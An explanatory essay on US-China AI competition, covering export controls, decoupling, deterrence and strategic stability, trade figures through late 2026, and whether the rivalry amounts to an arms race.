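# AI competition, economic decoupling and military deterrence between the United States and China

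## What do decoupling and deterrence have to do with AI?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. They are also military rivals and large trading partners, so their competition in AI is both economic and military. Both governments have restricted trade in goods that AI depends on, and some economists and political scientists expect such restrictions to separate the two economies. Both armed forces are adopting AI, and some strategists expect an arms race. Many in both groups also believe that the outcome they fear would make war more likely. Testing those claims requires a few ideas from political economy and nuclear strategy, nearly all of which predate modern AI.

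### Interdependence, decoupling and de-risking

Two economies are interdependent when each would suffer if exchange between them stopped. What political scientists call economic liberals think such ties discourage war. As Stephen Walt of Harvard explains in Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues' *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (2024), they reason that a state can get what it needs more easily by trading than by fighting, and does not want to lose the gains from trade by going to war. But when a government weighs war, its trade expectations (its beliefs about whether it will still be able to trade in future) may matter more than how much it trades now.

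Governments can also use economic ties as weapons. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, pointed out that global networks of finance, information and supply tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use it, can monitor what flows through the hub or cut off a rival. Weaponised interdependence is the use of such a chokepoint in a shared economic network to coerce others. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some with no American presence. The penalties hurt those firms because so much of world finance runs through the United States. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the general condition as an actor exploiting its position in a network for bargaining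 advantage. Liberal scholars had expected dependence to be mutual, which would limit such coercion.

A government that fears coercion by another country can cut ties with it. Decoupling is the deliberate or gradual cutting of trade, investment, technology and research ties between two economies. De-risking means cutting only the ties that create a dangerous dependence. Both commonly use export controls, which are government rules that ban or require a license for the sale of certain goods or know-how abroad.

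US officials say their policy is milder than decoupling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that the United States does not want to decouple. "We just need to de-risk," he said (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. A Chinese official cannot tell from that measure alone whether the United States is de-risking or decoupling, because a ban on one product looks the same whether or not more bans will follow.

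### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. It depends on what the other side believes, so a threat fails if the rival ignores or disbelieves it, as Freedman stresses in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*. A state can deter by denial, convincing the attacker that the attack would fail, or by punishment, threatening severe harm in return, which is what nuclear deterrence mainly relies on.

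A threat to retaliate is a weak deterrent if the weapons behind it would not survive a first strike. Freedman recounts that in the mid-1950s analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that a well-designed strike on an opponent's nuclear forces might leave it unable to respond. The remedy was a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Both superpowers eventually achieved this by putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. In the volume by Chivvis and colleagues, the nuclear analyst George Perkovich reports that Chinese officials still worry that accurate American missiles could destroy a large part of China's arsenal on the ground, and that American and Japanese missile defences could stop much of what remained.

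Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found nuclear strategy, recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that strategists took the word "stable" from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. An opponent who feels safe from attack has less reason to strike first. Schelling recalls that when US senators asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviets were making their missiles harder to destroy, McNamara answered that the Soviets could not think of attacking unless they believed themselves vulnerable to an American first strike.

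Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build arms. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) uses nearly the same two-part definition for nuclear weapons and describes it as one of the narrowest available. Michael Gerson finds in his chapter of the Colby and Gerson volume that no definition has ever been generally accepted.

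At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to seek a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, American officials often use "strategic stability" to mean reducing risk between rivals, while Chinese officials also include respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan. Arguments about whether AI could cause a war need the narrower American sense, because the Chinese sense would count an American arms sale to Taiwan as destabilising even if it made an invasion less likely.

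### The security dilemma, arms races and ordinary rivalry

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a fight. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Donald Trump's first term, described an acute security dilemma already existing between the two countries. It warned that autonomous weapons could worsen the dilemma by giving each government reasons to hide its work.

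An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side arms mainly in response to the other. If American firms and agencies would build much the same AI systems without a Chinese competitor, the two countries are in a technological rivalry rather than an arms race, like the one carmakers and aircraft makers have had for a century. Both sides can get richer from such a rivalry. Brookings objected to the "arms race" label on roughly these grounds, and cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the two countries would together capture 70 percent of the $15.7 trillion that AI was expected to add to the world economy by 2030.

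The American and Chinese AI strategies also differ more than the label "race" suggests. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that the United States is betting on the most capable models, while China is betting on spreading cheaper, good-enough ones through its economy and abroad. This is some evidence against a pure race, though the two militaries could still be reacting to each other while each government pursues its own industrial strategy.

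### Why AI belongs to both subjects

AI is a general-purpose technology that can raise output in most industries, so leading in it affects a country's whole economy. It is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Anthropic's Mythos model, for instance, can find software flaws that human experts had missed, which can help a bank repair its systems or an intelligence service break into them. A rule meant to keep AI from a foreign military therefore tends to keep it from foreign companies too.

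Training and running leading AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can design or make, most of them in the United States, allied countries or Taiwan. JPMorganChase calls hardware the clearest American advantage, but notes that China controls critical parts of the hardware supply chain, notably in minerals. Each government therefore controls chokepoints of the kind that Farrell and Newman described.

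AI capabilities are also hard to count or inspect. Cold War arms control relied on counting weapons, and satellites could photograph missile silos. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the models inside can do, and engineers can copy a finished model like any other file. Neither government has much incentive to disclose its progress or its difficulties. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers in January 2025 with its R1 model, which showed that the gap between the two countries was much smaller than they had assumed.

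### Two chains of argument

The economic argument runs as follows.

1. Both governments come to see leadership in AI as a matter of national security.
2. Each restricts the other's access to chips, capital, data or research.
3. The restricted side retaliates with the chokepoints it holds.
4. Companies and governments build duplicate supply chains, and the two economies separate.
5. Each country has less to lose from a war, and its leaders expect little from future trade.
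6. In a crisis, over Taiwan for example, leaders have one reason fewer to hold back.

Restrictions need not spread beyond a few key technologies. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, favoured a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for only those technologies. Evan Medeiros, in the volume by Chivvis and colleagues, thinks restrictions could keep getting stricter and covering more technologies as each country responds to the other's.

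Retaliation can also end in a truce. In 2025 China answered US tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). JPMorganChase observes that American dependence on such inputs has since made Washington reluctant to retaliate, so dependence may stop the cycle of retaliation before the economies separate. Walt notes that trade between the two countries reached a record in 2022 despite years of talk about decoupling, although that figure predates most of the chip controls.

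The most disputed claim is that less trade makes war more likely. If economic ties give the two countries ways to hurt each other as well as reasons for restraint, cutting the most dangerous ties could remove a source of quarrels. Christopher Chivvis, who led the Carnegie volume, thinks technological decoupling might reach its limits by the 2030s and that tensions would then ease.

The military argument starts from the same place and takes a different road.

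1. Both governments come to believe that AI will decide who prevails in future wars.
2. Each arms with AI, partly because the other does.
3. Neither can measure the other's progress, so each fears falling behind for good.
4. AI weakens deterrence, for instance by exposing nuclear forces to attack or by leaving leaders less time to decide.
5. War begins by miscalculation, by a first strike in a crisis, or as a preventive war, one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later.

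The fear of falling behind is strongest among people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. Either might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. (The White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In official American usage, the term therefore now covers all AI.) Some strategists propose a new form of deterrence based on this fear, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to disable any rival's attempt at AI dominance.

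The United States and China may not be arming in response to each other, which is what would make their rivalry an arms race. Whether AI can find submarines or disable command systems well enough to threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is a technical question, and a government would need to be very confident in the answer before risking its cities on it.

Fear that an advantage will soon disappear does not always lead to war, either. According to Gerson, the CIA estimated in November 1950 that Soviet leaders might deliberately provoke a war around 1952, when their relative strength would be at its height. No such war came. The United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union had 25, so the case also shows how badly officials can misjudge a rival's position even when the weapons can be counted.

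The causal chains through decoupling and deterrence both begin with the belief that AI leadership is a security matter, and both involve the same chips. An export control on those chips is both a trade restriction and a move in the military competition. A government that expects to lose its trade or its military position has reason to act early. Taiwan is the most likely place for a war and also the source of many of the chips. The remedies can conflict as well, because denying China chips may slow its military AI but may also persuade Chinese leaders that they have little future trade to protect.

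### Camps and dates

The main American camps disagree about how much to deny China and how much to sell to it. Those who put US primacy first, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, want to slow China's growth in advanced technology and keep US military superiority, and the Heritage Foundation (2026) wants arms sales to Taiwan kept out of any bargain with Beijing. Leading AI companies, and increasingly the Trump administration, see foreign sales as a source of strength and argue that export controls cost American firms the revenue they need to stay ahead. Advocates of coexistence, such as Walt, favour defensive military postures and continued trade.

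In China, advocates of self-reliance argue that more American curbs will only make China build its own AI supply chain faster. Asia Times found this view widespread among state media and commentators before the Washington summit. Advocates of dialogue, such as a centre at Fudan University (2026), call the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The government calls for stable relations and demands that the United States respect China's core interests.

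People in both countries who favour dialogue tend to propose confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduce the risk of one side misreading the other. These ideas often begin in Track II dialogue, in which experts from the two countries meet without representing their governments.

The main dates are these:

- **July 2017:** China publishes a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
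- **October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **2025:** The two governments exchange tariffs and export restrictions.
- **July 2025:** The United States publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **Autumn 2025:** Trump and Xi reach a trade deal in South Korea, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).
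- **February 2026:** The US government takes up the term "strategic stability" for its relations with China, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.
- **May 2026:** Trump visits Xi in Beijing.
- **September 2026:** Xi visits Trump in Washington, where they agree to set up a channel for AI incidents.

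## Does AI competition drive the two economies apart?

AI competition has largely separated the American and Chinese markets for advanced chips, but not the two economies as a whole. Trade in ordinary goods fell sharply in 2025, mainly because of tariffs imposed for reasons other than AI, and grew again in 2026. People who expect a wider break think each restriction makes another more likely, and parts of this cycle have been visible since 2018.

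### How one restriction leads to another

The cycle starts because the chips used for advanced AI have both commercial and military uses. Most weapons do not need the newest chips. Bradford, Li and Waxman point out in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the latest iPhone might use three-nanometre chips, while the latest American stealth fighter still relies on ninety-nanometre chips from about twenty years ago (a smaller number means a newer manufacturing process). Advanced AI does need the newest chips, and the same data centre can train a model for customer service or for military intelligence. Keeping these chips from a rival's military therefore means restricting one of the most profitable commercial products in the world.

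Farrell and Newman's account of weaponised interdependence explains why the United States can do this when most countries cannot. New firms in a network tend to connect to firms that already have many connections, which creates hubs that are hard to replace. Farrell and Newman call the power to monitor traffic through a hub the panopticon effect, and the power to cut others off the chokepoint effect.

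The US government has authority over Nvidia, whose processors most AI developers use, and over American companies that make chip design software and manufacturing equipment. Its foreign direct product rule extends that authority to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A Taiwanese chipmaker using American machines therefore needs an American license to make certain chips for a Chinese customer. But as Bradford and colleagues note, the Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so the US government needs Dutch help to keep those machines out of China.

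China's strongest hub is in minerals, where it refines most of the world's rare earths. Its rare-earth exports were worth $82 million in October 2026, compared with $39.6 billion for integrated circuits, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Stopping these exports, worth about $1 billion a year, could halt car and electronics factories with far larger sales. Trade totals are therefore a poor guide to how much two economies depend on each other.

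The restricted side can retaliate and build substitutes. Substitutes reduce both the cost and the benefit of a new ban. If Chinese companies buy their AI chips from Huawei, a new American ban loses Nvidia little, but it also achieves little because the buyers have another supplier. Whether Washington then restricts more or less depends on whether the cost or the benefit falls faster. Many accounts of decoupling assume instead that substitutes always speed up the cycle, because a ban costs less once the trade has gone.

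Developing substitutes for goods that the *other* side controls has a clearer effect. JPMorganChase observed that the United States has held back partly because it needs Chinese minerals. If it had its own refineries, it could tighten chip controls with less fear of retaliation, and China could restrict minerals more freely if it made good chips of its own. The cycle is more likely to speed up once both countries have these substitutes, which could take many years.

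### Why the small yard grows

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used Gates's phrase "small yard, high fence" in 2022 to describe the administration's policy of placing strict controls on a small set of technologies. That set has grown since then, and it would probably have grown even if nobody in Washington had wanted to decouple.

US export controls have kept expanding mainly because buyers and sellers move to whatever the rules leave out. The first AI chip rule, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the test for connection speed, which brought both chips under the controls. China can also try to make the chips it cannot buy, so the controls cover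 chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, the fast memory that AI chips need. A company on a US blacklist can buy through a subsidiary, and Chinese companies can rent American chips in Malaysia without importing any. Both of these routes have also led to new rules.

Chips also improve every year, so a fixed performance limit covers more and more products. By October 2023 the controls covered the RTX 4090, an Nvidia card for playing video games. Officials also have more incentive to restrict sales than to allow them, because Congress is more likely to question them about a chip found in a Chinese military laboratory than about a sale that an American company never made.

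Export controls can also narrow. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. It also set controls on some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Four months later, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm still sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

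### From tariffs to chips and rare earths, 2018 to 2025

The conflict began over issues other than AI. In July 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods after an investigation into forced technology transfer and intellectual property, though Trump complained at least as much about the trade deficit. China answered with tariffs the same day. In April 2018 the Commerce Department had banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month, and Trump lifted the ban that summer after the company agreed to pay a fine. The United States imposed restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and extended them in 2020 to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. In the ZTE and Huawei cases, American officials worried mainly about telecoms networks and sanctions violations.

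AI became a main target of US export controls in October 2022. According to Bradford and colleagues, US officials said the new controls were meant to deny China the chips behind its military modernisation, surveillance systems and broader economy. The last aim goes well beyond a "small yard" of narrowly targeted restrictions. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

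China responded to US export controls more quickly over time. In August 2023, ten months after the first AI chip controls, it began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It added graphite that December. The United States restricted high-speed memory on 2 December 2024, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day.

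Tariffs and technology controls then became part of the same dispute. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country. Both sides raised tariffs above 100 percent before agreeing to a pause in May. At the end of September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. Ten days later China announced a rule, much like the American foreign direct product rule, that would require a Chinese license even for foreign-made goods if they contained small amounts of its rare earths. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

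That fortnight in autumn 2025 is the best evidence for the cycle. A technical change to the American blacklist led to Chinese restrictions on minerals, which nearly led to a tariff on everything China sells to the United States. The events of April are weaker evidence, because China was responding to tariffs that had little to do with AI.

### What stands in December 2026

Trump and Xi stopped the escalation on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea, by agreeing to suspend the newest measures for a year. Older measures stayed in place, including the American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese licensing requirements of April 2025.

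The two governments have since extended the trade truce, but only by two months. Bessent announced the new end date of 10 January 2027 after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in September (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*). China announced its side of the extension on 9 November, a day before the original deadline (AsiaOne, 2026, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*). The extension includes the pause on the newer rare-earth curbs (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*).

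China has also paused port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 more, according to Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, in the state-run *Global Times*. In return, the United States has suspended its rule extending the blacklist to affiliates and some measures against China's maritime industry. China is still suspending its additional 24 percent tariff on American goods but is keeping a 10 percent tariff in place, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026).

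Each government has complaints about the other. Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The Chinese experts Ma interviewed urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Bessent wants to explore a larger deal. Until there is one, companies cannot plan on the truce lasting past 10 January.

The biggest American concession on AI concerned the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running models. Trump said after the Busan summit that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications one by one. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to enter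 the United States on their way from the Taiwanese factory and pay a 25 percent tariff there. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain the detour.)

In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology. It let in a limited number of chips case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The US licenses are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing requires the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland.

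The Express Tribune reported in November that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 Nvidia chips each and that around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared American export controls. Nvidia then said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

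In the same week, the United States also issued a rule to stop companies from getting round its export controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre serving Chinese-owned companies above a scale of 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit, and large AI data centres hold many thousands of chips. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,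 Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers.

Chinese and American policies now both restrict how Chinese AI companies use American chips. Beijing tells the companies to keep most of their American chips abroad, while Washington has made it harder for them to use the chips there. Both policies favour Chinese chipmakers, though only Beijing intends that.

### How far apart the economies are

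The American trade deficit with China has shrunk a great deal, while deficits with some other countries have grown. These are monthly deficits in goods, in billions of dollars:

| | September 2024 | September 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26.9 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Vietnam | 12.2 | 14.4 | 19.3 | 23.3 |
| Mexico | 16.0 | 17.8 | 14.8 | 27.5 |

The first two columns come from the trade summaries *Imports soar, exports plummet as trade deficit worsens* and *Trade deficit falls again as exports jump*. The July numbers are in *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), and the April numbers are in an earlier release by the same agencies.

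Total trade is a better measure of separation than the deficit, which is only the gap between imports and exports. China's trade with the United States rose 6.3 percent in the first ten months of 2026, measured in yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace in first 10 months* (2026). That rise recovered only part of the loss from 2025, when Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth. Meanwhile, China's trade with the whole world grew 20 percent, so the American share of it shrank by about a ninth in a year. China's share of American goods imports also fell, from about 22 percent in 2017 to about 13 percent in 2024.

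Direct investment, in which a company builds or buys a business abroad, fell earlier and further. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, put Chinese direct investment in the United States at about $46 billion in 2016 and $5 billion in 2018. Beijing had tightened its limits on capital leaving the country, and Washington was screening foreign buyers more strictly. Both changes came years before the AI chip controls. The main investment measure aimed at AI, a US rule, took effect in January 2025, when investment was already much lower. It banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing and required notice of others.

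Legal chip sales to China are now far smaller relative to the market than they were. Nvidia reported sales of $17.1 billion to China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025, or more than $4 billion a quarter. According to The Express Tribune, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-class products there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped. Official sales understate China's access to chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). There is no reliable public count of smuggled chips, and rented ones do not appear in customs data.

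Joint research held up longest. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, and that no other pair of countries wrote as many together. Growth slowed to 2.1 percent in 2021, before the chip controls began. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their science agreement but limited it to basic research, excluding critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Visas, funding rules and fear of investigation can stop an American and a Chinese professor from writing a paper together, though the chip controls do not.

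### How much is rerouting, and how much is AI?

Some of the lost trade continues through third countries. A Chinese company can send parts to Vietnam, assemble them there and ship the product to the United States as Vietnamese. In the 2023 World Bank paper *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?*, Caroline Freund and colleagues found that the countries replacing China in American imports tended to be closely tied to Chinese supply chains and were buying more from China themselves. The latest figures fit that pattern. Xinhua reported that China's trade with the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN rose 24.2 percent in the first ten months of 2026, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reported record American imports from Vietnam and Thailand in July.

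But AI has also raised American imports from Asia. The U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that imports of computers, computer accessories and semiconductors rose by $14.7 billion between June and July 2026. That is more than the whole increase in goods imports that month. Much of this is equipment for data centres. The American trade deficit with Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, was $18.1 billion in July, about twice its level in September 2025. Counting all these new imports as disguised Chinese goods would greatly overstate rerouting. Separating rerouted goods from the rest would take data on where the parts inside each product come from.

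Chip controls cannot explain the shrinking American deficit with China either. They limit what American companies sell, so their direct effect is to widen the deficit. Chips shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer do not appear in the statistics on trade between the United States and China. Tariffs are a much better explanation, since they raise the price of Chinese goods in the United States, and the deficit fell most steeply as tariffs rose.

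AI competition accounts for most of the separation in advanced chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing, and for part of it in investment and research. These areas are a small part of trade by value, but many other industries will come to depend on them. AI competition can also affect the rest of trade indirectly. In autumn 2025, for example, a dispute over technology controls brought the two countries close to another round of tariffs. So far, both governments have backed away when the harm from a wider trade dispute became clear.

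### Domestic politics pushes both ways

Bradford and colleagues argued in 2025 that most accounts of the conflict focus too much on threats and power and too little on domestic politics and law. They expected the United States to keep relying on export controls, which the president's officials can issue without a new law, rather than on large-scale industrial policy. They expected China to keep relying on state-led investment. They also argued that commercial and political pressures at home restrain escalation in both countries, making the future of the conflict somewhat less alarming than it looks from outside.

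Commercial interests have slowed decoupling several times since. Industry protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, and the decision to allow H200 sales to China followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

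Other domestic pressures also favour more controls. When the bureau announced the remote-access rule, it said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The two parties in Congress also agree on this subject more than on most. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that "our national security was jeopardized". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of having spent years boosting profits at the expense of national security. A company's successful lobbying against one restriction can later become the reason for a stricter one.

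Commercial interests seem to slow decoupling less in China than in the United States. Chinese internet companies need more computing power and wanted the H200, but their government kept out most of the chips that Washington had approved. It let some in, so the companies have some influence. The government seems willing to accept slower AI development for a time to build up China's own chip industry.

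Control by executive order also makes future trade uncertain. The Trump administration restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and later allowed sales of a much stronger chip. Officials could bring the restrictions back just as quickly, so Chinese planners have good reason to keep investing in substitutes even when Washington allows sales. This uncertainty affects whether lost trade leads to war.

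### The case for decoupling and the case against it

In 2019 Brookings called decoupling a form of self-harm. The American technology sector was the country's leading source of innovation and was closely tied to China's. The two sectors did joint research, and investors from both countries backed the same AI companies. Brookings accepted that the United States should protect some technologies, but wanted the protections to be precise. It cited the analysts Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, who expected that closing off the sector would help Chinese competitors gain ground, slow new breakthroughs, make American companies less competitive and raise costs for American consumers.

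Supporters of decoupling answer that trade in the most important inputs helps a military rival. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huang replies that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. People in both countries also argue that cutting some ties is worth the cost because it makes their own country less vulnerable to being cut off by the other. ZTE nearly collapsed in 2018 because it relied on American parts, and in 2025 American manufacturers depended on Chinese permission to buy rare earths.

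Laskai and Sacks were right about Chinese competitors, at least inside China. James judges that Chinese-made chips have already cornered the home market and that the H200 came too late for Nvidia to win it back. Export controls contributed by giving Chinese companies a strong reason to buy worse products from domestic suppliers, but Beijing had also made self-sufficiency in chips a goal well before 2022.

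The other predictions were less accurate. American AI has advanced very quickly since 2022. Nvidia lost much of its Chinese business, but demand elsewhere more than made up for the loss, and it became the world's most valuable company. American consumers did pay more for many goods, but mostly because of tariffs. Breakthroughs might have come even faster with open trade and more joint research, though there is no good way to check.

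Supporters of the controls also wrongly predicted that the controls could stay strict but narrow. They now reach data centres in Brazil and Thailand. China still has advanced chips and capable models despite the controls. Bradford and colleagues note that Huawei unveiled a seven-nanometre chip in 2023, and that DeepSeek said it had matched ChatGPT using about 2,000 of Nvidia's weaker chips, compared with a reported 10,000 chips for ChatGPT. These examples don't show whether the controls have slowed China enough to be worthwhile.

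Two of Brookings' own forecasts look more accurate now than when it made them. It listed as a possible Chinese weakness that the government might press companies to buy components at home instead of from global supply chains, as Beijing did with the H200. It also warned of separate technological spheres, with Europe, the Americas and Australia mostly using American technology and Asia, Africa and the Middle East mostly using Chinese. That division is far from complete. Southeast Asia buys from both countries and hosts data centres full of American chips, some of them serving Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for the region to keep dealing with both, since companies in Malaysia or Thailand now need American permission for chips that they might eventually be able to buy from Huawei without it.

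## Are the United States and China in an AI arms race?

The United States and China are both building AI weapons, partly in response to each other, and their companies compete to make the best models. As of December 2026, though, neither government was clearly racing to reach AGI first in order to dominate the other. People call all three kinds of competition an "AI arms race", so they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Pentagon drone contracts and good DeepSeek models, for example, do not show that either government is pursuing superintelligence.

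Academics mostly avoid calling the competition as a whole an "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tended to reject the term because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but accepted that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

### Military AI

The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a wider category that includes drones and uncrewed ships. American officials have said they are responding to China. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023, she said thousands of cheap autonomous systems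 would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops.

China does not publish figures on military AI spending comparable to those for the United States. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from purchasing records that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly in the range of American spending at the time. Chinese officials also describe military AI as a contest with the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council by China's ambassador, Zhang Jun. Zhang said that AI could change how wars are fought, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, and urged states to oppose the use of AI for military hegemony.

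Military AI is therefore the part of the competition that best fits the definition of an arms race. But the rivalry explains only part of the build-up. Both armed forces have watched cheap drones change the war in Ukraine, and China wanted forces that could take Taiwan long before modern AI. Nobody can tell from the published budgets how much either side would have spent without the rivalry.

### Competition between companies

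American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone, according to Transformer. Chinese models have still stayed close. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, according to figures Abiri cites. The comparison excludes unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger.

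Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was getting closer to this. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

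The companies' ambitions do not show what their governments want. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, argues that American companies are racing each other to AGI, and that they mention Chinese AGI mainly to justify what they want from Washington.

### Is either government racing to AGI?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing strictly. A government races if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a government would avoid rules that slow its own developers and would try to slow its rivals.

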